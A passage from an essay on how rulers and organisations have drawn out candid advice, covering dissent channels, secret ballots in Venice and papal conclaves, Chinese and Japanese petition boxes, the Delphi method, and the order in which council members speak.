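The unit had existed for half a century, yet *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026) finds groupthink, contempt for the enemy and overconfidence in technology before both attacks. Having an office for dissent may even have led people to assume that somebody else was dealing with groupthink. In August 2026, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026) described testimony from soldiers and lookouts that people were still afraid to raise warnings. The October Council, which collected the testimony, represents survivors and bereaved families and is campaigning for accountability, so its evidence is not neutral, but a unit at headquarters does not help lookouts who are afraid to speak up.

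### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In 1971, after hundreds of its employees had protested against the invasion of Cambodia, the US State Department gave employees who already disagreed a way to write to the secretary of state, rather than assigning anyone to disagree. Under the department's Foreign Affairs Manual, the policy planning staff had to acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The rules prohibited reprisals, and anyone who retaliated could be disciplined. The channel was only for disagreements about policy, not complaints about management.

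Such a rule might do little to protect its users, as one of the earliest dissent messages showed. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, sent a telegram signed by twenty American officials, protesting at the US government's silence while the Pakistani army killed civilians in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, were cultivating Pakistan as a go-between with China. They did not change course, and Blood lost his post.

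Later messages had mixed results at best. Fifty-one diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government in 2016. Secretary of State John Kerry met some of them, but the policy stayed the same. In 2017 about a thousand employees signed a message against President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go.

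The Kabul message of 13 July 2021 is a better case for the channel. About a month before Kabul fell on 15 August, twenty-three diplomats warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and asked for faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the message and replied. The next day, the US government announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the Americans. That was too soon for the message to have caused the plan, but the message may have helped speed up what followed.

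In February 2025 Trump issued an order making failure to carry out his foreign policy faithfully grounds for discipline, including dismissal. The order did not contradict the rule against reprisals, since an officer could still disagree in writing and then do as he was told, but it gave cautious officers another reason to keep quiet. The department also made "fidelity" a criterion for promoting diplomats. Even so, by early March more than 700 employees had signed a message against dismantling USAID, the foreign aid agency. The administration went ahead, and USAID stopped running aid programmes on 1 July.

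The known record is skewed because messages with many signatures on famous disputes leak, while a quiet one about fishing rights or a visa rule may succeed without anyone outside hearing of it. On the big decisions, however, the channel has produced replies much more often than changes of policy.

### When the objection had to be answered

| Case | Could the critic see the evidence? | Did anyone have to reply? | Could the critic hold up the decision? |
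|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy groups, 1986 | Yes | Yes, by revising the plan | Yes |
| Promoter of the faith before 1983 | Yes, and he could call witnesses | Yes, the candidate's advocate | Yes, though the pope could overrule him |
| George Ball | Mostly | No | No |
| Israel's contrary-case unit | Yes | Apparently not | No |
| Dissent Channel | It depended on the writer's job | Yes | No |

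Ball and the Israeli unit had plenty of access to evidence, but that was not enough. Officials had to reply to Dissent Channel messages, but this did not give the channel much influence because a planning official could write a courteous answer while the policy went ahead. Assigned dissent did better where a proposal could not proceed until someone had answered the objection. That person then had to deal with the objection whether or not he thought the critic believed it.

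Five cases are a small sample, and the two successful arrangements had easier conditions. Students working on a business case have no patron, and a pope often had little personal stake in a candidate. Johnson could have promised to delay a decision until somebody had answered Ball in writing, and then broken the promise. But breaking it would at least have been visible, unlike thanking Ball and carrying on.

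The experiment by Greitemeyer and colleagues suggests that a patron could also look for someone who already disagrees before assigning anyone to dissent. Johnson had such a person in Ball, and would have done better to stop calling him a devil's advocate and give him some power to delay the decision.

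## Hiding who gave the advice: secret ballots, petition boxes and confidential reports

President Johnson knew who had written each memorandum against the war in Vietnam, so he could discount them as the work of his devil's advocate. Knowing who gave the advice also lets an angry patron punish the adviser. Hiding the adviser's name can help with both problems, but a lot depends on whom it is hidden from.

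### Hidden from whom?

Advice is *anonymous* if the patron does not know who gave it, like an unsigned note pushed under a king's door. It is *confidential* if the patron knows the author but nobody else does, like a Jesuit consultor's sealed letter to Rome. In a secret ballot, everybody knows who voted but sees only the totals.

People often call all three methods "secret", but they don't all hide the adviser's name from the same people. A confidential letter to the king may be enough to protect a clerk who accuses a minister of theft, because the clerk is afraid of the minister. It doesn't protect a minister who writes that the king's war is a mistake, because the person he fears is the king, who knows who sent the letter.

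| Arrangement | Whose reprisals it prevents | Can the patron ask the author questions? | Can anyone punish a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous advice | The patron's and everyone else's | No, unless a go-between passes them on | No |
| Confidential advice | Everyone's except the patron's | Yes | Yes, the patron can |
| Secret ballot | Everyone's, unless the total gives the voters away | No | A vote states no facts to lie about |

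Anonymity can fail to protect advisers even when everyone keeps the rules. If twelve councillors unanimously reject a king's plan in a secret ballot, he knows that every one of them opposed him, whereas a vote of seven to five would have hidden who did. An unsigned note about a conversation between three people has very few possible authors, and a ruthless patron can punish all of them.

(Someone can also hide the patron from the adviser. The experiment with Chinese civil servants did this by concealing who would evaluate them, and a person consulting an AI system can withhold his identity.)

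### Cloth balls in Venice

Members of Venice's Great Council voted by dropping balls into boxes that officials carried along the benches. Each box had one compartment for yes and another for no, and each patrician put his hand inside so that his neighbours could not see which he chose. Gasparo Contarini, a sixteenth-century patrician, explained in his book on the Venetian constitution that the balls were linen because people might have heard where a harder one fell.

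To fill a post, members first drew balls from an urn, and those who drew gold ones went off in groups to nominate candidates. The whole council then voted while the candidates and their close relatives waited outside. A patrician could therefore reject a friend of the doge while the doge watched, or a powerful fellow patrician whose goodwill he might need at the next election.

The Venetians also hid who would elect the doge. From 1268 they alternated draws and votes through nine stages. They drew thirty names and reduced them by lot to nine, who chose forty, and so on until a final group of forty-one elected the doge with at least twenty-five votes. A rich candidate could not bribe the forty-one in advance because nobody knew who they would be. If the forty-one were considering someone in the room, he went out while they raised objections, then came back to answer them before the vote. He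 could therefore correct a false story, which a ballot alone would not have let him do.

Venetians sold votes even under a secret ballot, which should discourage bribery because the buyer cannot check how each man voted. Donald Queller, in *The Venetian Patriciate* (1986), documented canvassing, vote-selling and cheating with the balls used for voting, often by poor patricians who needed the salaries of office. A man who paid fifty voters and received thirty votes knew that at least twenty had cheated him. He did not know which ones, but he could refuse to deal with the whole group again.

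### Voting for the next pope

Cardinals who elect a pope are choosing their own patron, and anyone who openly opposes the winner may spend the rest of his career under him. In the sixteenth century, faction leaders often settled the election by "adoration". They led their followers to kneel before a candidate, and other cardinals hurried to join in because anyone who remained standing was conspicuous.

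Gregory XV became pope by acclamation in February 1621. That November he issued a bull that made secret written voting the normal method of electing a pope, and in March 1622 he set out the ceremony in detail. Cardinals could still elect by acclamation, but only unanimously.

Each cardinal wrote his own name at the top of a paper, his candidate's in the middle, and a number and a short text, usually from scripture, at the bottom. He disguised his handwriting, then folded and sealed the top and bottom so that only the candidate's name was visible. At the altar he swore that he was choosing the man he believed God wanted elected, then put the paper in a chalice. Three cardinals drawn by lot counted the votes, another three collected votes from the sick, and three more checked the count. Afterwards they burned the papers.

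A candidate needed two thirds of the votes without counting his own. If sixty cardinals voted, he needed forty votes from others. A total of forty-one was enough, since at most one could be his own. If he had exactly forty, the officials had to find his ballot by its number and text and break the seal to see whether he had voted for himself. The numbers and texts also let them check an extra round, in which cardinals could switch to another candidate but could not vote for the same man twice.

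In 1945 Pius XII found a simpler way to stop a candidate from winning by his own vote. He required one vote more than two thirds, so a candidate who voted for himself still needed two thirds of the total from the other cardinals. Cardinals then no longer had to write their names on their ballots.

The first conclave under Gregory's rules lasted nearly three weeks in the summer of 1623 and elected Urban VIII. Factions survived, and their leaders could compare the votes promised with the count, as in Venice. Catholic monarchs also continued to veto candidates through friendly cardinals, most recently in 1903. But a cardinal could now oppose the likely winner in secret. It is hard to say how many did so, partly because the ballots were burned.

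### Empress Wu's bronze box

A ruler can learn from a ballot what his advisers prefer, but not why. For their reasons he needs something in writing, and Chinese governments had collected letters in boxes long before Empress Wu. In the first century BC the governor Zhao Guanghan used a box with a narrow slot that let letters in but not out. According to the official history of the Han dynasty, he protected his informants by cutting their names off the letters and pretending that sons of the powerful local families had written them. The families became bitter enemies.

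Yang and Liu (1998) trace the use of petition boxes through the Liang, Tang and Song dynasties. The boxes were meant to get letters to the ruler or the responsible office without anyone holding them up on the way.

Wu was ruling through her youngest son when she installed her bronze box in 686. It had four compartments, though some accounts describe four separate boxes. The eleventh-century historian Sima Guang records that one compartment took applications for office, another took criticism of the government, and a third took complaints of injustice. The fourth was for omens and secret plots.

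Wu must have known who many of the informers were, although Sun (2023), in *Ancient Snitches*, calls the tip-offs anonymous. She gave them horses for the journey to court, fed them like high officials, and promoted those whose information proved correct. Sima Guang also writes that one of her official critics took charge of the box and accepted papers only from people an official would vouch for.

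The campaign of denunciation began before the petition box. In 684 some palace guards were drinking together when one said he would rather serve the emperor whom Empress Wu had deposed. Another slipped out and reported him. Wu's government beheaded the speaker, hanged the others for being there and promoted the informer.

Informers whose stories turned out to be false went unpunished. Punishing them would have deterred liars, but also some honest informers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful accusation is worth 20 to the accuser. A liar with a 10 per cent chance of convincing the court expects to gain 2 if there is no penalty for failure. With a penalty of 30, he expects to lose 25 and keeps quiet. But the same penalty turns an expected gain of 10 into an expected loss of 5 for an honest informer who can prove his story only half the time, so he keeps quiet too. Wu tolerated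 the false reports because she wanted the true ones, and because her hold on power was still weak. The Song emperor's later compromise, which punished only accusers who knew they were lying, would have been better for her subjects.

Officials soon used the compartment to plot against their enemies. One early victim was the man who had made the box. According to a story in the *Taiping guangji*, a tenth-century collection, only he had the skill to build it. Someone soon dropped in a note accusing him of making bladed wheels, which had killed many government soldiers, for a rebel army. He confessed under interrogation and was executed.

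A few years later, the elderly minister Wei Xuantong was falsely accused of disloyalty. Wu's system had given informers better access to her than a senior minister had. Sun recounts that a colleague suggested Wei invent an accusation against someone else, so that he could get an audience with Wu and defend himself. Wei refused and was executed.

McMullen credits Wu with opening more channels to junior officials and commoners, though he thinks the arrangements for commoners under the Tang were little more than symbolic. Later emperors kept the boxes. In 724 Xuanzong forbade their keepers to retain copies of submissions or interrogate the people who brought them, which suggests that keepers had been doing both. He sometimes rewarded good advice with money but did not act on it, and people whose submissions annoyed him could be punished severely.

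### Denunciation boxes in Venice

Venice had slots for written accusations in the walls of the Doge's Palace and elsewhere in the city, and some slots were carved as faces or lions' mouths. Different government departments had their own slots for offences such as smuggling, tax fraud and blasphemy. One inscription in the palace invites secret denunciations of anyone who hides favours and offices or conspires to conceal the income from them.

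A "secret" accusation in these inscriptions could still be signed. If so, the magistrates knew the accuser's name but kept it from the accused. They could question the accuser and later reward or punish him. In 1387 the Council of Ten ordered unsigned accusations to be burned. Later rules allowed exceptions for serious public matters, but the magistrates first had to agree by a large majority to consider the note. They also, sensibly, wanted named witnesses, whom they could question in place of the unknown author.

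Magistrates could still be badly misled by informers whose identities they knew. In April 1622 the Council of Ten had Antonio Foscarini, a senator and former ambassador to England, strangled for selling secrets to foreign powers. Within months the authorities discovered that their informers had lied, and executed two of them. In January 1623 the Ten publicly declared Foscarini innocent. The authorities could punish the informers because they knew who the informers were. But the secrecy that protected the informers had kept Foscarini from confronting them and perhaps showing that their story was false.

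Venetians used these boxes mainly to report one another's offences. The boxes worked better against corrupt officials than against bad policies, as does most confidential reporting.

### Yoshimune's box in Edo

Tokugawa Yoshimune, Japan's shogun (military ruler) from 1716 to 1745, set up a petition box outside the judicial offices in Edo, now Tokyo, in 1721. According to the historian Shigeo Negishi (2020), the notice announcing the box opened with a complaint about unsigned letters criticizing the government, which people had been leaving outside official buildings or sticking to the gates. The government said it would ignore such letters from then on, and required petitioners to give their names and addresses. It burned unsigned petitions unopened.

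The notice called for ideas that would benefit the government, reports of misconduct by officials, and complaints about lawsuits that lazy officials had delayed. It banned petitions that served private interests or grudges, spread rumours, or concerned cases still before a court or not yet submitted to the proper office.

The most famous petition came from Ogawa Shōsen, a town doctor who asked for a hospital for the sick poor. Yoshimune opened one at Koishikawa in 1722. Huebner's *Tokugawa Yoshimune and his healthcare projects* reports that it was designed for 40 inpatients but had 57 in 1724, along with 314 outpatients. It stopped taking outpatients because it had too few doctors. Corruption and careless staff later damaged its reputation, but it survived until the 1860s.

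Ogawa's petition changed what the government did, and he came to no harm. But his proposal was welcome to Yoshimune, who already kept medical books beside his seat and was expanding the medicinal garden where the hospital would stand. The case of Yamashita Kōnai, a masterless samurai, is a better test of how Yoshimune treated unwelcome advice. Yamashita used the box in 1721 to criticise Yoshimune's austerity programme. Yoshimune praised his frankness and rewarded him, but kept the programme.

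Historians disagree about how much else the petition box achieved. *The Role of “Petition Box” in Pre-modern Japanese Policy* presents it as a check on corruption and a source of good ideas and new talent. SamuraiWiki (2014) adds that Edo's fire brigades have been traced to petitions. It also says that the shogunate extended the system to Kyoto, Osaka and Sunpu and kept it until 1868.

Negishi thinks the box was mostly a way for the shogun to look attentive. He argues that the government ignored and burned most petitions, and he knows of only a few besides Ogawa's that led to a policy. He has found more cases of people punished for what they submitted, although those in the shogunate's collection of criminal precedents all involved prohibited subjects. In his view, Yoshimune mainly wanted information about his own officials. The shogun had raised taxes, but people blamed the officials who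 collected them, and he could appear to be on the people's side by punishing some of those officials.

Negishi's explanation fits the rules well, since two of the three subjects Yoshimune asked for were failings of officials. The box could still be useful, because a ruler could learn from it that his judges were delaying cases, which they would not have told him themselves. But if Yoshimune burned most of the petitions, historians cannot calculate how often he acted on a good one.

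### What people wrote in Tosa

More evidence survives from Tosa, a domain on the island of Shikoku, where the lord Yamauchi Toyonobu set up a petition box in 1759. The historian Luke Roberts has studied its petitions, and SamuraiWiki summarises how it worked. The box stood just outside Kōchi castle, deep in the samurai district, so a farmer needed some courage to approach it. Once a month the chief inspector opened it and took the petitions to the lord. Clerks then copied them for other officials to read and discuss.

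Some of the first petitioners objected to having to sign, asked for more boxes, and warned that corrupt inspectors might see petitions before the lord did. Tosa too officially required a name and address, but its administrators kept unsigned petitions and may have read them. Some petitioners used false names. Others signed but insisted that they had discussed their ideas with nobody, which protected their families and assured the lord that they were not organising opposition.

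*Voices of dissatisfaction and change* (Roberts, 1998) quotes a villager, Kihei, who wrote to Toyonobu in 1759 that he would put his fear aside and say what he thought of the government. Kihei said that officials were stealing public money and had not improved since the lord called for reform a few months earlier. He also said that forced labourers were badly paid and managed, that samurai children were destroying crops for fun, and that people blamed the officials' immorality for storms and for a fire at the temple of the lord's ancestors. Other petitions contain similar complaints.

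Nearly 150 petitions survive from the first twelve years, or about one a month, but a scholar before the Second World War reported thousands in the archives. The petitions came from almost every part of the domain and from many social groups, though not from women or outcastes. The government very rarely punished anyone for them. Tosa's box therefore did well on the first and third tests, unwelcome advice and freedom from reprisal, even though most petitioners signed their names. A lord may find it easier to tolerate criticism from a villager than from a minister who could replace him.

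It is harder to say what the petitions changed. Toyonobu gave government posts to some independent scholars whose advice impressed him. Roberts (1998) argues in *Imagined economies* that the domain's samurai rulers also gradually adopted the thinking of merchants, who used their petitions to argue that policy should serve the prosperity of "the country", by which they meant Tosa. In 1764, for example, the head of a merchant house reminded the lord that he had asked for ideas of this sort.

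Historians had usually credited samurai officials with this idea, so the petitions are valuable evidence that merchants were promoting it earlier. But the rulers took up advice that helped them stay in power. Roberts explains that the idea appealed to them because it gave them a reason to support trade and to limit the costly service that lords owed the shogun.

A signature also let a conscientious lord find out more about a complaint. Ikeda Mitsumasa, lord of Okayama, set up a "remonstrance box" in 1654 after floods had worsened the domain's problems. He sent an aide into the countryside to investigate the petitioners' complaints and met some of the petitioners himself, which he could not have done if their letters had been unsigned.

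### The Qing palace memorials

Any subject could in principle use the Japanese boxes, but the Kangxi emperor of China chose his correspondents. From the 1690s he asked trusted officials to write to him privately, bypassing the clerks and grand secretaries who ordinarily read reports before he did. His son, the Yongzheng emperor, gave far more officials this right. Sun cites a count of more than 22,000 secret memorials in Yongzheng's thirteen-year reign, or between four and five a day.

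An official wrote the memorial himself and sent it to the palace in a locked box, to which he had one key and the emperor had the other. The emperor wrote comments on it in red ink and sent it back. The official read them and had to return the memorial, so that he could not keep the emperor's words or show them to anyone later. In 1704 Kangxi told Cao Yin, who ran the imperial textile works in Nanjing, not to let anybody else write his secret reports, and ended by telling him four times to be careful.

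This system kept advice confidential and made it easy to ask questions about it. Yongzheng often used his replies to demand more detail, scold an official for a vague report or try out a policy before announcing it. A governor could discuss a half-formed idea without publicly committing himself to it.

It also made officials check on one another. A governor, his governor-general and their subordinates could all write to the emperor without knowing what the others had written. A governor who hid a failed harvest risked having the provincial treasurer report it. The Jesuit general gained a similar advantage by comparing consultors' letters, but a Qing emperor could also dismiss, imprison or kill the people who wrote to him.

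Another problem was that the red comments showed officials what the emperor thought. In 1724 and 1725 Yongzheng turned against Nian Gengyao, a general who had been one of his closest supporters. He wrote to other officials that he distrusted Nian and encouraged them to keep their distance. Accusations followed, and Yongzheng ordered Nian to kill himself. As in Prendergast's model of yes-men, advisers who know the patron's opinion can tell him that he is right. Accusations from officials who had read the emperor's comments were therefore not independent evidence against Nian.

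In *Soulstealers* (1990), the historian Philip Kuhn describes a worse failure under the next emperor, Qianlong. In 1768 rumours spread that sorcerers were cutting off men's braids to steal their souls. The governor of Shandong reported arrests and confessions. Qianlong, who suspected sedition, wrote angrily to governors who had found no sorcerers, and they began to report some. The governors' men had tortured the suspects. When senior officials questioned the prisoners again, the confessions proved unreliable, and Qianlong ended the hunt that autumn.

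The governors' letters to Qianlong were still confidential, but he was the person the governors feared. Ministers who could speak to the prisoners directly corrected him by examining the evidence a second time.

### The Delphi method

In the early 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method for combining experts' opinions without letting the experts meet. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. An organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind them but without names, and asks for revised answers. After several rounds, the organiser reports the group's median or average.

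Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early trial in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Seven experts had to imagine themselves as Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds the range was 167 to 360.

The agreement was impressive, but nobody could check whether the answer was right, and agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy. Delphi improves the result only if the people who are most wrong move furthest. Suppose the true figure is 100 and five experts first say 40, 60, 70, 95 and 100, giving a median of 70. If each moves halfway towards the median, the answers become 55, 65, 70, 82.5 and 85. The range halves, but the median is still 70. If instead the two best-informed experts keep their answers and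 their reasons persuade the others to move to 70, 80 and 85, the median rises to 85.

Dalkey later tested the Delphi method on factual questions with known answers. His 1969 report covers about 13,000 answers from fourteen groups. Anonymous feedback made the groups' estimates more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made them worse. In a review of later studies, Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) found that Delphi beat a simple average of individual opinions in twelve studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

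Fred Woudenberg, reviewing the evidence in 1991, found no clear sign that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of combining judgements, and attributed much of the agreement among participants to pressure to conform. Harold Sackman, himself at RAND, complained in the 1970s that anonymous experts did not have to answer for careless opinions. Rowe and Wright's count is the better evidence on accuracy, but many of the experiments they counted used students and general-knowledge questions, and researchers ran "Delphi" in quite different ways.

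For a patron, the organiser may be the most useful part of the method. He knows who wrote each answer, so he can pass back a question or ask for evidence without telling the patron who the expert is. This removes much of the disadvantage of anonymity, as long as the organiser does not also depend on the patron. Experts can also change their minds without embarrassment, because only the organiser knows what they said in the first round.

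None of these experiments tested a panel run by a ruler the experts feared. A minister who chooses all the experts can fill the panel with people who already agree with him. If he sends his own estimate with the first questionnaire, the experts may move towards it even though he will never know which of them did.

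## Running the council: who speaks first, and what is written down

Most patrons don't send their advisers questionnaires. They hold meetings, where the advisers hear one another and the patron is usually in the room.

In AD 15 the Roman senate tried Granius Marcellus, the governor of Bithynia, for treason. According to Tacitus, his accusers said he had spoken ill of the emperor Tiberius and had replaced the head on a statue of Augustus with one of Tiberius. Tiberius was so angry that he announced he would vote too, openly and on oath, which obliged the other senators to do the same. Gnaeus Piso asked him when he meant to vote. Piso said he would have something to guide him if Tiberius went first, but was afraid of disagreeing with him by accident if Tiberius went last.

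Tiberius regretted his outburst and moved to acquit Marcellus of treason. Piso's unwelcome question seems to have changed the decision, and he came to no harm for it. (He died five years later while on trial for other charges, including that he had poisoned Tiberius's adopted son.) But Piso was an aristocrat who had once been consul alongside Tiberius, and he did not argue that Marcellus was innocent. He only asked about procedure, and presented the question as a worry about his own obedience.

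A patron who speaks last instead of first makes his advisers guess his view rather than copy it, but he still hears what each of them says. Most rules about speaking order deal only with copying.

### Juniors first

In the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law completed in about AD 200, the greatest judge gives his opinion first in cases about money or ritual purity. In capital cases the judges begin "from the side", where the least important of them sit (*Mishnayos Sanhedrin Perek 4 Mishnah 2*). *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) cites the Talmud's reason for the rule in capital cases, which is a verse in Exodus. The rabbis read it as forbidding anyone to speak against the chief judge, so the juniors have to speak before he does.

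The rabbis presumably took more care over capital cases because nobody can reverse an execution. Under the same chapter, judges may acquit on the day of the trial but must wait until the next day to convict. But Jewish courts under Roman rule had generally lost the power to execute anyone by the time the Mishnah was complete, so these rules are better evidence of what the rabbis thought wise than of what courts did.

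Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sanhedrin.4.7* mentions another example, the trial of Queen Vashti in the Book of Esther. Vashti had refused to appear at the king's banquet, and he was furious. The last-named of the Persian nobles spoke first and advised the king to get rid of her, and everyone agreed. Letting a junior speak first did not help Vashti, because the whole court already knew what the king wanted.

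Armies and navies adopted the same rule for courts martial, with junior officers giving their opinions before senior ones. England's Articles of War of 1672 required each captain to give his opinion in turn, from the youngest up to the president. A nineteenth-century writer on military law explained that the officers were serving under the president's command, so a junior who voted after him might have to contradict him openly. Admiralty instructions of 1861 also required the junior officer to vote first.

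In an Australian case in the 1990s, judges had to decide whether the order of voting matters once people have talked for a long time. A lieutenant colonel, a major and a captain tried Sergeant Wayne Hembury on charges connected with alleged sexual harassment. The judge advocate, who advised them on the law, mistakenly told them to vote in order of seniority. They deliberated for about an hour and three-quarters and convicted him on three charges. An appeal tribunal upheld the convictions because it thought the three officers must have learned one another's views well before they voted. The Federal Court dismissed a further appeal by three votes to two.

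In *Hembury v Chief of the General Staff* (1998), the High Court of Australia quashed the convictions. Justice McHugh reasoned that people change their minds during discussion, and that the president may only have gone through the evidence without saying which way he leaned. So the junior officers might have learned his final view only when he voted.

The army had a better argument against making junior officers vote first. Officers voted aloud, so the president would hear a junior disagree with him whatever the order. The army also said the rule had made sense when the senior officers of a man's own regiment decided his promotion and courts martial could have people flogged or hanged, but was no longer needed. It was right about voting aloud, because voting first keeps a junior from copying his superior but doesn't hide his vote.

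British courts martial now use separate rules to stop junior members from copying their seniors and to protect them from reprisal. Under the Judge Advocate General and Military Court Service's *The Court Martial and the Summary Appeal Court Guidance* (2026), the most junior member still votes first. The armed forces also may not consider a member's performance on the court when deciding on promotion, and members swear never to reveal how anyone voted. American courts martial address both problems with a secret written ballot for the verdict and sentence.

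### Benedict and Bacon on taking counsel

A patron may want to hear from juniors for what they know, as well as to protect them from their seniors. *Of Calling the Brethren for Counsel* (CCEL), a chapter of Benedict of Nursia's sixth-century rule for monks, requires the abbot to call together the whole community for important business, because God often reveals what is best to the younger monks. For minor business he need ask only the seniors. He then thinks the matter over and does what he judges best.

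The monks have to advise humbly and may not stubbornly defend their opinions. A monk who disputes insolently with the abbot faces punishment. Benedict wanted to prevent quarrels among men who would live together until they died, but the abbot decides what counts as insolence. A young monk can safely mention something nobody else has noticed, but if the abbot dismisses it for a bad reason, the monk may not be able to tell him so. Benedict reminds the abbot that he will answer to God for his decisions, which would restrain only an abbot who took the warning seriously.

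In *Of Counsel*, Francis Bacon, the English philosopher and lawyer who became lord chancellor, tells kings to take opinions "both separately and together". He thought people spoke more freely in private and more respectfully in front of others. He therefore recommended hearing junior counsellors mostly in private, so that they would speak freely, and senior ones mostly in company, so that they would stay respectful.

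He also warns a king who presides over his council not to show his inclination too much, or his counsellors will sing him "a song of placebo" (Latin for "I shall please"). This is much the same problem as in Prendergast's model of yes-men. He adds that counsellors should study their master's business and not his character.

Bacon also thought seating mattered, because a few people at the top end of a long table decide everything, whereas a council at a square table or in seats around the walls makes more use of those who sit lower down. He recommended presenting an important question one day and discussing it the next, since most councils in his time talked things over casually and rushed to a decision. He preferred impartial people on committees to a balance of strong partisans, so he might not have liked having a devil's advocate.

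A king who follows this advice has to keep his opinion to himself for a day or more while people try to guess it. Counsellors who have served him for twenty years will probably guess correctly.

### Kennedy's absences

A patron can also stay away while the council meets. In AD 16 Tiberius said he would be away, and Piso argued that the senate should carry on without him to show that it could. Asinius Gallus replied that nothing the senate did would be impressive enough unless it happened in front of the emperor. In the passage from Tacitus reproduced by Classical Wisdom, Tiberius listened in silence while they argued, and the senate postponed the business.

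During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a group known as the ExComm advised President Kennedy on how to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. His brother Robert, the attorney general, later wrote in *Thirteen Days* that the president deliberately stayed away from some of its meetings so as not to inhibit discussion. Robert explained that even strong men often recommend what they think the president wants to hear.

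Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library who listened to the secret recordings of the meetings, calls the claim about the absences "demonstrably false" in *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy missed sessions on 17 October and from the afternoon of 19 October to the next afternoon because he was campaigning outside Washington. He kept those trips because cancelling them might have revealed that something was wrong. He attended every White House meeting held while he was in the city.

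The sessions President Kennedy missed may still have been franker, but his absence was not a method for making them so. A patron's absence does little for candour if his brother stays in the room, and Kennedy's advisers had good reason to think he would hear what they said. Scientific American's *RFK’s Secret Role in the Cuban Missile Crisis* says Robert Kennedy spoke privately with other advisers and reported the conversations to the president. On one tape, the president whispers a difficult question for his brother to put to the head of the CIA.

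The president's presence did not always silence people, either. On 27 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed that the Soviets remove their missiles from Cuba and the Americans remove theirs from Turkey. Almost all of Kennedy's advisers urged him to his face to refuse, although he was plainly attracted to the idea. He overruled them and secretly accepted, and few historians now think the advisers were right.

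### What copying costs

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed why a patron should care whether his advisers think for themselves. If five advisers each have a 70 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and each judges independently, a majority will be right 83.7 per cent of the time. If the other four copy the first speaker, the council is right only as often as he is, 70 per cent of the time.

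| What the other four advisers do | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| All judge independently | 83.7% |
| One copies the first speaker | 78.4% |
| Two, three or four copy him | 70% |

Two copyists do as much damage as four, because with the first speaker they already form a majority.

The patron also becomes too confident. If he has no opinion of his own and five independent advisers agree, the chance that they are right is 98.6 per cent. If four of them were copying the fifth, the chance is only 70 per cent, but he still hears the same advice from five people. That difference could reasonably decide whether he goes to war.

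Copying the first speaker can make a council less accurate even when he is its wisest member. Suppose he is right 80 per cent of the time and each of the other four members is right 70 per cent of the time. If they copy him, the council is right 80 per cent of the time, but if all five judge independently and the majority decides, it is right 86.3 per cent of the time.

Independence is hard to achieve, though. Advisers who have read the same mistaken intelligence report will make the same mistake in separate rooms. (Five copies of one AI model would have this problem to an extreme degree.)

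Putting juniors first does not guarantee independence either, since everyone else may copy them. In the Roman assembly that elected senior magistrates, one group of younger citizens voted before the rest, and officials announced its choice immediately. Brunt (1961) notes that the assembly tended to follow that choice.

### When juniors first gives the wrong answer

Ottaviani and Sørensen worked out when the rule fails. In their model, advisers want only to be thought well informed once the truth comes out, and neither fear the patron nor care what he decides. Each speaks once, in front of everybody, and everyone knows how reliable each adviser is. An adviser whose private information contradicts what he has already heard may conclude that his information is probably wrong and that sharing it would make him look foolish. He then agrees with the others, and his information is lost.

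One of their examples has four advisers, who are right 62.5, 64.3, 73.5 and 83.3 per cent of the time. Call them Ann, Ben, Carl and Dora. Suppose a king who has no idea whether to attack a city asks them in that order. Ann has information in favour of attacking and says so, and then Ben does too. The chance that attacking is right is now 75 per cent.

Carl comes next. Even if his information were against attacking, the chance would fall only to about 52 per cent, so he says yes whatever he knows, and the others learn nothing from his answer. Dora's information is against attacking. Because she is so reliable, it brings the chance down to 37.5 per cent, and she says no. The king calls off the attack.

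But suppose Carl's information actually favoured attacking. With that information included, the chance that attacking is right is 62.5 per cent, so the king has made the wrong choice. He would have done better to ask Dora before Carl. After she says no, the odds are close enough for Carl's own information to decide the question, and he has reason to report it honestly.

| Order | Whose information the king receives | Chance that attacking is right | Decision |
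|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Carl, Dora | Ann, Ben and Dora | 37.5% | Call it off |
| Ann, Ben, Dora, Carl | All four | 62.5% | Attack |

The best speaking order depends on how reliable each adviser is, and with five or more advisers there may be no order that brings out everything that matters. Replacing one adviser with a better-informed one can even make the council's decisions worse, because the others then defer to him.

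Herding of this kind, in which advisers give reasonable weight to what several others have said, can do far less damage than copying one man. Take the five equally reliable advisers again, each right 70 per cent of the time, and suppose that an adviser reports his own information when it and the earlier opinions leave him evenly torn. The advisers then start to follow one another only when one side is two opinions ahead. The council is right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83.7 per cent for independent advisers and 70 per cent for copyists.

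It is sometimes better for the senior adviser to speak first. Suppose everyone at court begins 75 per cent sure that a war is right. A junior who is right 70 per cent of the time and has information against the war will still think the war is probably right, and will keep quiet. A senior who is right 85 per cent of the time will speak against it, and the junior can then do the same. *Information aggregation and the order of speech*, a master's thesis that follows up this work, finds that with two advisers, starting with the senior generally brings out more information. Letting them choose when to speak works better than any fixed order.

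Few real patrons know exactly how reliable their advisers are. A simpler solution is to have everyone report at the same time, without hearing the others. In the model, this works perfectly when the question starts out evenly balanced. The patron can then hold the discussion, which is close to Bacon's advice to ask people both separately and together. The model leaves out the fear of reprisal, which these methods don't remove. An adviser who is afraid of the king will write what the king wants to read, even alone.

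### Korea's court historians

A written record adds readers who were not at the meeting, some of whom may judge the advisers years later.

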